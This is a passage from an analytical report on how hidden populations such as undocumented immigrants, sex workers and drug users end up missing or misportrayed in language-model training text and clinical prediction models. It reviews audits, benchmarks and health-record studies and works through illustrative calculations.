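Similar losses occur in image data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a filter that uses a model called CLIP to keep the 30 percent of web images that best match their captions. The filter rejected images more often when their captions contained words such as "lesbian" and "transgender". In a sample of about 11,000 single-face images, those that software labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42 percent before filtering and 64 percent afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion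 amplification" because the filter widens an existing gap.

### Why the audits cannot measure hidden people

All these audits depend on detecting a dialect, a word such as "gay", a famous name or a page of self-description, so they cannot measure what filters do to people who leave no sign of membership. If a man writes about insomnia without mentioning that he injects drugs, an auditor cannot tell that he belongs to the group. Dodge and colleagues did not try to identify authors from minority groups, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable. The ethical problem is worse with a hidden population, because a file showing which pages its members wrote would itself be a list of people who have tried to avoid being listed.

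The conversation test in *Data Caricatures* suggests a safer approach. Researchers could ask members of a hidden group for permission to run their interview transcripts through the filters, alongside interviews with other people on the same subjects, and publish only the scores. This would measure loss at the last stage, filtering, without adding anyone's words to a corpus. It would not show how much text the group never wrote or later deleted.

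### Who rates the answers

Members of hidden groups could still influence a model as paid raters, but identity and payment checks probably deter many of them. In the survey that Reason reported, 22.1 percent of the sex workers had lost access to a payment processor. The English Collective of Prostitutes objects to Meta asking for government identification in ban appeals, because providing it could expose people to investigation or discrimination. Neither source studied rating work, but people who will not show identification to recover years of their own writing seem unlikely to show it for a temporary job.

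Members of hidden groups who pass the checks have little reason to tell an employer that they belong to one. A firm's records would look the same whether it had a dozen undocumented raters or none.

Recruiting raters from hidden groups in proportion to their numbers would barely change the model. Suppose 60 percent of ordinary raters prefer answer A to answer B, while members of a hidden group, who make up 1 percent of all raters, always prefer B because they know A would put them in danger. Raters would then choose A 59.4 percent of the time, and under the formula developers use to fit reward scores, A's lead over B would shrink only from 0.41 to 0.38. To use the group's knowledge, the developer would have to give its members' answers extra weight or ask them specifically about the questions that affect them.

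A few members may also disagree with each other. The three annotators in *Data Caricatures* agreed well on whether a text contained features of their dialect, with a kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Their kappa was only −0.02 on whether a text reinforced stereotypes about the dialect's speakers. A developer who had hired only one of them would have got a clear answer without learning that the other two might have judged differently.

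## What language models learn when outsiders write the text

Hidden groups contribute little text to training corpora, but police forces, courts, doctors, journalists and political opponents write a lot about them. How often a corpus mentions a group is therefore a poor guide to how many of its members wrote any of the text.

The number of pages that mention a group doesn't show how much its members wrote. Millions of web pages mention newborn babies, who have written none. Right-handed people wrote most of the web, but hardly anyone describes a writer as right-handed. Hidden groups tend to be more like newborns, because outsiders write most of the text about them. Suppose 1,000 pages about a town mention people who inject heroin, and the police press office wrote 600 of them, reporters 300, a clinic 60, and four users the other 40. Someone who counted mentions would conclude that the corpus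 covers the town's heroin users well, although only four of them wrote anything.

Training on these pages blends the voices. Let s be the share of the text that members wrote. Let p_in(w) be the probability that a member's sentence continues with the word w, and p_out(w) the same probability for an outsider's sentence. If nothing in the sentence reveals who wrote it, the prediction with the lowest average error is

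q(w) = s × p_in(w) + (1 − s) × p_out(w)

Suppose members complete "heroin users avoid the clinic because they are" with "afraid" half the time, and outsiders 5 percent of the time. If members write 4 percent of the text (s = 0.04), the model gives "afraid" a probability of about 7 percent, close to the outsiders' figure.

Many sentences contain clues about who wrote them. "When I was using" probably comes from someone who has used drugs, and a model that learns such clues can partly separate members' writing from outsiders'. But novelists also write as "I", and members who fear exposure leave the clues out.

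Models can pick up outsiders' vocabulary along with their opinions. *Lost in Translation* (2023) gives the example of models calling undocumented immigrants "illegals", even after developers have tried to remove harmful text. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that models used in policing could repeat victim-blaming language from their training text or from officers' statements. Neither the example nor the warning shows how often this happens.

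### Comparing models with members and outsiders

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) is the most direct test of whether models sound like outsiders. Some researchers and companies already use models in place of survey respondents, telling a model to answer as a woman or a Black man would. Wang and colleagues compared such answers with those of real people. They use "misportrayal" for a model's tendency to speak for a group as outsiders imagine it, and "flattening" for its tendency to show less variety than the group has.

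The researchers chose 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, including some combinations of race and gender. For each identity, they recruited 100 US members through an online panel and 100 non-members who answered as they imagined a member would, for a total of 3,200 people. None of the 16 is a hidden population, although some people with a disability or a non-binary identity conceal it.

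Everyone answered in their own words. One question was about what it is like to have the identity in American society today. Two more were about political opinions on topics where an election survey had shown large differences between the groups (for gender, immigration and gun regulation). Participants in the race and gender groups also did labelling work, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

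The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, all from 2023. Each produced 100 answers per question when prompted to speak from the perspective of, for example, "a non-binary person living in America". The researchers then deleted phrases such as "as a woman" so that the labels would not affect the comparison.

The researchers used six measures of how far each model's answers were from the two sets of human answers. Two used the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the words and word pairs in two texts that appear in only one of them. Two more used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. For each method, the researchers calculated the average distance to all the human answers and the distance to the nearest one. The last two measures compared ratings on a five-point scale, such as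 how hard life sounded. By this test, a model misportrays a group if its answers are significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

On the question about life in America, six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, which gave 48 comparisons, the models were closer to outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The labelling tasks showed no such effect, and members and outsiders hardly differed on them.

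In one answer, GPT-4 misportrayed people with impaired vision when it was asked to discuss immigration as one of them. It mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imagining blindness might well start with that difficulty, but a blind person might discuss immigration without mentioning sight.

It is surprising to find White people at the top of the list, since they wrote much of the English-language web. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race because they regard it as the norm, so the phrase "White person" comes disproportionately from others. The researchers suggest that non-binary people and people with impaired vision are there because outsiders discuss them a great deal. They did not count who writes what, so both explanations are hypotheses.

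If they are right, a group can write a great deal and still be misportrayed, because its portrayal depends on how much of the text that names the group comes from its members. For hidden groups, this means that collecting more posts from people who leave out their status would not change what a model associates with "undocumented immigrant".

A test by Wang and colleagues supports this. Most online text carries its author's name but not their race, so the researchers replaced "a Black man" in prompts with names such as Darnell Pierre. The models' answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of group members, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama-2. This method cannot work for most hidden groups, because no surname indicates that someone sells sex or lacks a visa.

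Some of the human answers may have come from a chatbot. One of the researchers read eight sets and estimated that 6 of the 100 outsiders imitating non-binary people had used a model, compared with 2 of the non-binary participants. For women, the estimate was 8 outsiders and none of the women themselves. Answers written by a model resemble other model answers, so this would make models look closer to outsiders than they are, especially on the two measures that use only the nearest answer. For men and Millennials, the estimate was higher for members of the group than for outsiders. The six measures also use the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be.

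### Why the answers are so alike

Flattening was more widespread than misportrayal. All four models gave a narrower range of answers than the members did, on nearly every measure of variety and for nearly every identity. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. Models playing a non-binary person repeatedly mentioned the hardship of having their pronouns ignored. The non-binary participants varied more, and one used both "he" and "they".

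Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the likeliest text, but that can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 60 percent of a group's texts express one view, 30 percent a second and 10 percent a third. A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average error of 0.90, using the −log p measure from pretraining. A model that exaggerates the most common view, predicting 90, 8 and 2 percent, has an average error of 1.21. Pretraining therefore penalises exaggeration, and answers sampled from the first model would be as varied as the text.

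The text may be less varied than the people, however. Four heroin users cannot supply the range of views that four hundred could, and outsiders may repeat the same few stories. A model may also see too few examples of the rarer views to learn them. Both problems could arise because too few people from the group write about themselves. Later training may also have taught the model to prefer one safe answer. The answers from Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training examples, also varied less than those of the human participants. But that model had still learned from example answers, and the study included no model that had only been pretrained, so later training could still be a cause.

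Developers can make answers more varied by raising the temperature, a setting T that changes each probability p to p^(1/T) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1.4, probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent become about 53, 32 and 15 percent. A higher temperature also makes nonsense words more likely. At 1.4, GPT-4 became incoherent, and its answers still varied less than people's, except in their unusual wording.

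Some researchers use identity prompts only to get a wider range of answers, for instance when testing a product. Wang and colleagues found this unnecessary on three such questions, because every model gave its widest range of answers to prompts that did not mention a sensitive identity. For most models, short invented biographies with details such as a cat named George produced the widest range.

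Another experiment from the same summer measured how alike a model's texts about each group were, without using any human answers. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each, such as stories and biographies, about men and women from four US racial and ethnic groups. They compared the embeddings of every pair of texts written from the same prompt. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, but only 0.04 between women and men.

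The racial differences held up under six other measures of similarity, but they are modest. The error margins are misleadingly small because the 13 million comparisons reuse the same 52,000 texts. The most similar pair of stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice". A model that repeatedly generates such stories leaves out most of what African American men do, even though the stories are not false. These groups do not avoid being recorded either, and the model is more than three years old.

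### What newer models have changed

Nobody appears to have repeated Wang's comparison with human group members and outsiders using models from 2026. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) still treats misportrayal and flattening as unsolved. It describes a method that adjusts a set of simulated people until their personalities match a global survey, but argues that this leaves both problems unchanged.

The closest recent test concerns Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch whose speakers have no particular reason to hide. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), researchers had models rate it against Standard Dutch, with and without an instruction to answer as a user of Straattaal or as an outsider. Before the researchers took that instruction into account, nearly all the models gave stereotyped ratings on nearly every attribute. Some models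 rated the two varieties more than 40 points apart on social class. These ratings are evidence about prejudice towards speakers and do not show how well a model can speak for them.

More recently, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 42 models gave similar answers to open-ended questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objected that similarity means little without a human baseline, since people asked for a metaphor about time may also choose a river. Wang and colleagues had such a baseline. Without one, Lee and colleagues could still compare groups with one another.

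*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures and found that between 2024 and 2026 models became "more like themselves but not more like one another". Repeated answers from a single model grew more alike, so there is little reason to expect that flattening has gone away, though the study did not examine identity groups. It also found that embeddings capture only part of what readers perceive as similar, which weakens any result based on embeddings alone, including Lee's.

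### A divided literature that seldom asks about hidden groups

Researchers disagree about whether models represent people well. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 211 papers available before December 2024. By their classification, 29 percent concluded that models are representative, 34 percent that they are partly representative, and 32 percent that they are not. The rest reached no conclusion.

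The favourable papers were often less specific. Thirty percent of them gave no results for separate groups, compared with 10 percent of the unfavourable ones. Among favourable papers that dealt with race, 47 percent did not list the racial categories they used, compared with 9 percent of the unfavourable ones. Only 22 percent of all papers covered genders other than men and women, and 36 percent never defined the population they meant. The reviewers also counted a paper as favourable if it presented a successful method for reducing bias, so the 29 percent figure probably overstates the share that found an ordinary model representative.

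The form of the questions matters too. Papers that judged models favourably as advisers relied more on multiple choice. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) illustrates how little such tests can reveal. It collected 5,750 questionnaire responses per model on beliefs about gender and sex, assigning the models male and female personas of five ethnicities. The answers varied greatly between models but hardly at all between personas. In Wang's free-text data, by contrast, the models' answers differed more between identities than people's did.

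Hidden groups are almost absent from the review. Its coding scheme has no category for drug use, sex work or imprisonment, and its table of examples contains the word "undocumented" once. The scheme can also make relevant work hard to find. The 211 papers include a test that covers both sex work and drug use, but the table cites it only as an example of racial categories.

### Tests on people with reason to hide

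Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *SocialStigmaQA*. They took 93 conditions that carry a stigma in the United States, from facial scars to selling sex, and inserted each into 37 everyday situations. One prompt says that a job candidate has the condition and asks whether to hire them. Variations in wording brought the total to 10,360 prompts, which they gave to two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2.

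Between 45 and 59 percent of the answers went against the stigmatised person. The conditions with the most biased answers included having sex for money, using cocaine recreationally, dealing drugs and having HIV. Race and gender tended to produce less bias. Sex workers and people who use illegal drugs are hidden populations. Sex offenders also ranked near the top for bias, but they are not a hidden population because US authorities publish lists of them.

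A model may tend to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the question, so the researchers also ran the same situations without mentioning any condition, as a baseline for these percentages. The table gives the share of Flan-T5's answers that counted as biased and, for the baseline, the share that would have counted as biased if the prompt had mentioned a condition.

| Answer that counts as biased | How the model answered | No condition mentioned | Condition mentioned |
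|---|---|---|---|
| "No", for example to hiring someone | Directly | 22% | 84% |
| "No" | After reasoning step by step | 12% | 59% |
| "Yes", for example to refusing a patient | Directly | 0% | 7% |
| "Yes" | After reasoning step by step | 36% | 49% |

Mentioning a stigma clearly made the model less likely to favor hiring or recommending people. It had a much smaller effect on questions where "yes" was the biased answer, and nearly three-quarters of the biased answers in the last row would probably have occurred without it. The baselines are rough because they rest on only 37 prompts. The models also date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

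*SocialStigmaQA* tests how a model advises other people about a sex worker, not whether it can say what a sex worker would say. It had no human participants. Its results would look the same whether the bias came from missing authors or from prejudice among those who did write.

*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to comparing text about a group with text written by that group. The researchers asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person, and the other applies it to someone who is straight or not transgender. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the first sentence a higher probability. A score of 50 is neutral, and the 20 models tested averaged 66.5.

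The researchers then trained 16 of the models further, once on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and once on tweets, with about 4.1 million sentences in each set. They expected the tweets to work better because members of the community had written them. *Towards WinoQueer* (2022) first stated this hypothesis. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with news and to 49.5 with tweets. For BLOOM-560m, the news articles raised the score by 9 points, while the tweets lowered it by 23.

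The average of 49.5 is close to the ideal score of 50 only because large misses in both directions cancel out. After training on tweets, half of the models scored below 50, meaning they now attached the stereotypes more readily to straight people. The average distance from 50 was 16.5 points before the extra training, 9.2 after the news and 7.5 after the tweets, so the tweets did better than the news by less than two points.

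It is also uncertain who wrote the tweets. The researchers found them through hashtags, many of them used in campaigns against bills restricting transgender rights, and supporters who are not LGBTQ+ use those hashtags too. The tweets may have worked better because they were friendlier, or just because they were tweets. The survey recruited through LGBTQ+ groups, university mailing lists and social media, which closeted people may avoid, and most respondents were American. *WinoQueer* therefore mostly reflects people who are open about being LGBTQ+, and it cannot show how models portray gay people in countries that punish homosexuality.

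The evidence on other hidden groups is even thinner. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) included migrants among its personas because earlier studies had rarely done so, but a migrant persona is not necessarily undocumented. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) tested predictions of reoffending, which do not show how a model would speak for a former prisoner. *Words Matter* (2024) concerns drug use, but it proposes using models to reduce stigma in online conversations. None of these studies compared a model's answers with answers from members of these groups.

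### Other explanations

Training after pretraining may produce some of the same effects. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* traced many of the models' shared habits to the stage at which they learn from example answers, and found that later training on human preferences changed only some of them. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models on a moral dilemma and found different, sometimes opposite, biases. If the web were the only cause, models that learn from much the same web should have similar biases. However, the study could not explain the differences because the companies do not disclose their training. Later training is a strong rival explanation for flattening, since missing authors are only one of several possible causes. It is less convincing for misportrayal, because a preference for safe answers would not obviously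 make a blind persona talk about not seeing the border.

The wording of prompts can also change results. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that altering a prompt shifted the gender bias it measured. In *SocialStigmaQA*, calling the candidate a perfect fit cut Flan-T5's biased "no" answers from 84 to 47 percent. The similarity between answers seems to depend less on wording. In *Artificial Hivemind*, average similarity was 0.82 for repeated prompts and 0.78 for paraphrased ones. Wang and colleagues tried four versions of their instruction and got similar answers from every model except GPT-3.5, though Llama-2's differed slightly. That check covered only one identity, Black women, and a question about holidays, so it is weak evidence about other identities and questions.

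Human prejudice is the competing explanation that is hardest to separate from missing authors, because it would remain even if everyone wrote. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked people and models survey questions about social perceptions, and both gave more negative stereotypes of these minorities. A model that had learned faithfully from a prejudiced public would do the same. Lee and colleagues also cite psychological research in which members of lower-status groups saw their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. More text by members of these groups might therefore reproduce some of that uniformity.

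Even if members of a small group had no reason to hide, outsiders could still write most of the text about them. Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of the population, and each member writes ten times as much about the group as the average outsider does. Members would still produce only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.99), or about 9 percent, of the text about the group.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

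To isolate the effect of missing authors, researchers would have to change who wrote the text and keep everything else the same. They could start with a group that does not hide, such as people with impaired vision, to avoid putting anyone at risk. They would commission text from members and outsiders with the same subjects, length and format, and have both write in the first person and name the identity. They would then train copies of one small model on corpora that mention the group equally often, with members writing 0, 5, 25 or 50 percent of the mentions.

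Three variations would test the other parts of the argument. The first would keep the amount of text by members fixed but raise the number of members who wrote it from 20 to 2,000. If missing authors cause flattening, the answers should become more varied. The second would delete every sign of membership from the members' text, which should undo the benefit if labels matter as much as Wang and colleagues suspect. The third would replace the members' text with text by outsiders who express the same opinions, to test whether authorship matters beyond the opinions expressed. *WinoQueer* could not separate these effects.

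The researchers would ask each model the same questions in several wordings, before and after the same later training, and compare the answers with those of members who had written none of the text. If misportrayal fell steadily as the members' share of the text rose, even before the later training, the shortage of member-written text would be a cause. If misportrayal appeared only after the later training, that training would be the cause. If models still sounded like outsiders when members had written half the text, the cause would have to be something else, such as prejudices that members share or the identity prompt itself.

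Researchers running such an experiment would still be assuming that the members who write resemble those who do not. They could test that by leaving out members selectively, for example everyone who distrusts hospitals, and measuring how much the model's answers changed. This would imitate text missing not at random, with the advantage that the researchers would know what the omitted members think.

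## Prediction errors when people are missing from records

A hospital's predictive model is trained on patients' files rather than web text, so it can make errors about people who avoid institutions. Some have no file, and others have files with so little in them that untreated illness looks like health. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* raises both problems for psychiatric data, noting that marginalised groups may be absent and that a patient with no diagnosis on file may be well or may have seen a doctor elsewhere.

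A model can overestimate risk when people are missing from its training records. Suppose 100 people in a neighbourhood get chest pain and 20 of them need a hospital bed. If all 100 go to the emergency department, the admission rate in its records is 20 percent. If fear keeps 40 of the milder cases at home, the rate among the other 60 is 33 percent. A model trained on those records will overestimate the risk for the next person with mild pain, unless the records describe severity well. The 2025 records of the Los Angeles hospitals that Millman wrote about fit this pattern. If the sickest people also stay away, the model can underestimate risk instead.

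### Two people with the same illness

Thin records usually make a model underestimate risk. Ana and Rosa are both 50, and both have diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed. Ana went to a clinic four times last year, and her file contains one high blood sugar reading. Rosa is undocumented and avoids clinics. Their health plan wants to invite high-risk members to a prevention programme, so it fits a model to predict who will receive a diabetes diagnosis within two years. Suppose the result is

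risk = 1/(1 + e^−(−4 + 0.5v + 1.5h))

where v is the number of visits last year and h is 1 if the file contains a high reading. Ana's risk comes out at 38 percent and Rosa's at 2 percent, so the plan invites Ana.

The model may be right about the outcome its developers chose. Ana is more likely to receive a diagnosis, because she will be in a clinic when someone orders the test. The plan's mistake was to treat the chance of a diagnosis as the chance of being ill. The same thing happens on a larger scale if 1,000 members attend clinics, 1,000 avoid them, and diabetes is equally common in both groups:

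| | Attend clinics | Avoid clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Have undiagnosed diabetes | 200 | 200 |
| Receive a diagnosis within two years | 160 | 40 |
| Average risk the model learns | 16% | 4% |
| True share with diabetes | 20% | 20% |

Removing the visit count from the formula would not solve the problem, because the training data would still label 160 of the avoiders' 200 cases as healthy. Adding more records of the same kind would only make the 4 percent figure more precise.

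### Deleting entries to imitate missed care

Researchers usually cannot measure how much missing records harm predictions, because they don't know what is missing. In *Mining for Equitable Health*, Getzen, Ungar and colleagues (2022) deleted entries from real intensive care patients' records to imitate different levels of access to care.

The simplest way to do this is to delete entries at random, but that understates the problem. A patient with diabetes may have both a diagnosis and an insulin prescription on file. If a researcher deletes half of all entries at random, only a quarter of such patients lose both, and a model can still recognise the rest from what remains. But a patient who never saw the doctor would have neither entry. If the two entries always disappear together, half of the patients lose both. Getzen and colleagues therefore used a medical knowledge graph, a map of which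 diagnoses, drugs and tests belong together, to decide what to delete.

Deleting linked entries damaged the models' predictions more than deleting entries at random. The damage was greater for groups that tend to have less access to care or seek less of it. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Getzen and her colleague Qi Long said missing data had a worse effect for Black patients than for white patients. They reported strong disparities in models that predicted future diagnoses of hypertension and diabetes.

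This study used real patients' records but simulated the gaps in them, so the size of the disparity depends partly on how much data the researchers chose to delete. Black patients in the United States are underserved, but they are not a hidden population. Everyone in the data had also reached an intensive care unit, so the experiment can simulate incomplete records but not the absence of people who never go to a hospital.

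Missing data does not always harm the same group. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, by Teeple, examined a tool for emergency department triage. Missing information about patients' medical problems had only a small effect on the tool's accuracy, and the effect was slightly larger for white patients than for Black patients. The paper's starting point, that doctors underdiagnose many conditions in Black patients, would suggest a result like Getzen's instead. The older file may matter less in triage because a nurse records the patient's current condition on arrival.

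### Gaps that researchers observed

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) examines real rather than simulated gaps in medical records. The study used data from All of Us, a US research programme whose volunteers answer health surveys and share their medical records. Among 134,513 participants, 43 percent had had trouble affording care in the previous year and 35 percent had delayed it. The researchers compared the illnesses that participants reported with those in their records.

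For 29 of 37 conditions, the files of people who had cost problems or delays in getting care were significantly more likely to omit an illness the person had reported. The differences were modest. Among people who reported hypertension, it was missing from the files of 47 percent of those with poor access and 41 percent of everyone else. For depression, the figures were 64 and 60 percent. Because omissions were also common among patients with no trouble getting care, most of the gap in these records had nothing to do with access.

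Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict new diabetes diagnoses over two years. It identified 66.4 percent of new cases among people with standard access, 58.2 percent among those with cost problems and 57.0 percent among those who had delayed care. The published margins of error are less than one point, which is hard to believe because only 0.6 percent of the 52,046 people in this part of the study, about 312 across all groups, received a diagnosis. With 100 cases in a group, chance alone could move these percentages by nearly ten points in either direction. The model identified a smaller share of cases among people with worse access, as expected, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

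Adding people's own reports of their illnesses to the model raised the share of the cost group it identified from 58.2 to 69.4 percent. Self-reports might help less with hidden populations. Drug use disorder, like some other conditions, appeared more often in medical files than in people's own answers, probably because of stigma. The study also did not measure fear of being recorded, and people with that fear are unlikely to give a government research programme access to their medical files.

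Zink and colleagues could not check the diagnoses that the model had to predict, which came from the same files. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when recorded diagnoses are wrong because doctors test some groups less than others. They simulated 50,000 patients, a fifth of them in an under-tested group. In each period, patients with early disease had a 5 percent chance of being tested if they were in that group and a 10 percent chance if they were not. If doctors had tested the under-tested group as often as everyone else, they would have found 34 percent more cases in it than an ordinary model predicted.

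To correct this, the researchers used the stage of disease at diagnosis. They assumed that late disease has symptoms severe enough to get anyone tested, so an excess of late diagnoses in a group implies that doctors missed early cases. A statistical model estimates how many they missed and fills in the likely diagnoses before training. In the simulation, this reduced the shortfall from 34 to 2 percent. In British records of kidney disease, where the under-tested patients were those without diabetes, the shortfall fell from 55 to 1 percent. The kidney result is weaker evidence because nobody knows how many cases doctors missed, so the comparison relies on the method's own estimate.

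None of these patients were avoiding being recorded. If people fear hospitals enough to avoid them even when they have advanced disease, the assumption about late diagnosis fails, and the method will underestimate how many cases are missing.

### Fear, cost and lack of insurance

Unauthorised immigrants in the United States leave thinner medical records than other people. *Comparison of Use of Health Care Services and Spending for Unauthorized Immigrants* (Wilson, Zallman and colleagues, 2020) analysed a national survey of 47,199 adults from 2016 and 2017. The survey did not ask about legal status, so the researchers used a program to predict it, which classified 1,304 respondents as unauthorised. Average yearly spending on care was $1,629 for this group, $3,795 for other immigrants and $6,088 for people born in the United States. Among people who visited a doctor's office at least once,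 unauthorised immigrants averaged 4.1 visits a year and US-born people averaged 7.1.

Age, insurance and other characteristics explain much of this difference. The unauthorised group was 12 years younger on average than the US-born group, and 47 percent of its members had no insurance, compared with 6 percent. After the researchers adjusted for these characteristics, unauthorised immigrants were about as likely as US-born people to have used each kind of care, but their spending was still lower, at $4,105 compared with $5,490. A model that treated spending as a measure of need would therefore rate them about a quarter less needy than US-born people with the same recorded characteristics.

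The adjustment may also hide some of the effect of fear. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) reports that immigration fears lead some families to drop their coverage, including for children who are US citizens. Anyone who adjusts for insurance will then attribute this effect of fear to lack of coverage. Wilson and colleagues also adjusted for the number of chronic conditions, which averaged 0.35 in the unauthorised group and 1.22 among US-born people. The unauthorised group was younger, which explains part of that gap, but if some of their conditions were undiagnosed, the adjustment made them look healthier than they were.

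Finding out why people missed care requires asking them. In the 2025 survey of 1,805 immigrant adults by KFF and the New York Times, 29 percent had skipped or postponed care in the past year, up from 22 percent in 2023. Of those, 19 percent blamed immigration-related concerns, which is between 5 and 6 percent of all immigrant adults, so most of the missed care had other causes. The proportion is probably much higher among undocumented people. The figure usually quoted for their children is that 58 percent of likely undocumented parents had a child who missed or delayed care, but it includes care missed because of cost, lack of insurance and inconvenient appointments as well as fear.

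A model cannot distinguish these reasons for missing a visit, because each leaves the same gap in the record. Fear may also make people ill. In the same KFF survey, 77 percent of likely undocumented immigrants said that immigration worries had harmed their health since January 2025. Some of the people with the fewest records may therefore be getting sicker.

### Withdrawing data after collection

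People can also leave a dataset. European Union law gives them a right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions. Dam, Henzl and Klausner (2023), in *Delete My Account*, tested how such requests might affect predictive models. They found no research on who makes these requests, so they invented the patterns of deletion.

One study tested four common types of model on four public datasets, which had between 830 and 30,162 records and covered subjects such as income and breast tumours. In some runs, the researchers deleted records at random. In others, they made certain people's records more likely to be deleted, for example by doubling the chance for patients with malignant tumours or people with high incomes. Random deletion made the models' scores fluctuate a great deal, though on average it did less damage in the two larger datasets. The effect depended strongly on the dataset,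 the amount deleted and the assumed pattern of deletion.

Doubling a person's chance of leaving a dataset is a mild form of selection. If half of the tumours in a dataset are malignant and a fifth of all records disappear, with malignant cases twice as likely to disappear as benign ones, the malignant share falls only from 50 to about 46 percent. A hidden group that withdrew almost completely would change the data much more.

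Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, tested stronger selection using datasets on income, bank marketing and reoffending. They deleted 1, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training records at random, which had no clear effect on fairness between groups defined by sex, race or age. In a separate test, they deleted half the records of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group and retrained the model from scratch. Fairness changed only slightly, and accuracy changed by less than 5 percent.

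The experiment chose people only by group, so it does not show that selective deletion is harmless. Suppose a group has 1,000 records, and 300 of its members are ill. Deleting half the records without regard to health leaves about 150 ill people among 500, which is still 30 percent. If the same number of people withdraw but 250 of them are ill, only 50 of the remaining 500 are ill, and the rate falls to 10 percent. People who withdraw out of fear are likely to differ from those who stay, which makes their data missing not at random, and Zhang and colleagues did not test that case.

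Retraining a large model after every deletion request takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that remove a person's influence with less. One of them, SISA, divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Only the models trained on the deleted records need retraining. In Zhang's tests of selective deletion, a version of SISA that put the people most likely to request deletion into the same parts came closest to giving both groups equal rates of favourable predictions in nine of ten comparisons. To use this version, a developer must know in advance who is likely to request deletion, which for undocumented patients would mean marking their files.

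*Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents an unlearning method for models trained with a penalty for treating two groups differently. Most unlearning methods cannot handle these models because the penalty compares people in one group with people in the other, so removing one person changes many comparisons. The new method closely matched the accuracy and fairness of full retraining, whether the deleted people came from the minority, the majority or both at random. But if the remaining records misrepresent a group, both the retrained model and the unlearned model will misrepresent it too.

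### Why ordinary tests miss these errors

Developers usually test a model on records they set aside before training. Zhang and colleagues deleted people only from the training data, so their test data still contained everyone. Dam and colleagues deleted people from the whole dataset. This is closer to real life, because a person who avoids a hospital is missing from both the training and test data drawn from its records.

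Even if a few avoiders appear in the test data, an overall score can hide the model's errors on them. If they make up 5 percent of the test data and the model's error rate for them doubles from 15 to 30 percent, overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. In the study by Zink and colleagues, a standard measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk did not differ significantly between the access groups, although the model missed more cases in the groups with poor access.

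Reporting results for each group separately does not help when the recorded answers are wrong. In the health plan example, the model predicts that 4 percent of the avoiders will receive a diabetes diagnosis, and 4 percent do. The model would score perfectly on this test, although 20 percent of the avoiders have diabetes.

A test that counts only recorded diagnoses can penalise a better model. Suppose 200 people who avoid being recorded have diabetes, and 40 of them later receive a diagnosis. A new model flags 90 of the 200, including 30 of the 40. The test would show that the model found 75 percent of cases, when it found 45 percent. It would also count the other 60 correct warnings as false alarms. A developer who relied on this test would prefer a model that flagged only the 30.

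The problem also affects large models pretrained on millions of health records and then adapted to particular tasks. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that such models can mistake record-keeping habits for facts about health, and that common evaluation tasks tend to hide the mistake. It proposes checking for statistically unusual records, but acknowledges that this would miss records that look normal because a biased process produced them. Rosa's nearly empty file is one such record, since thousands of healthy people have files like it. Discovering the error would require testing the blood of Rosa and people like her, whether or not they go to a clinic.

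## Reweighting and robust training

Developers who have only a few records from a hidden group can make those records count for more. Survey statisticians do this through post-stratification. They divide the population into cells, such as women under 30 in one region, find the average answer in each cell, and combine the averages according to each cell's share of the population. In practice, each respondent gets a weight:

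w = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the sample

If a cell makes up 10 percent of the population but 5 percent of the sample, each of its members counts double.

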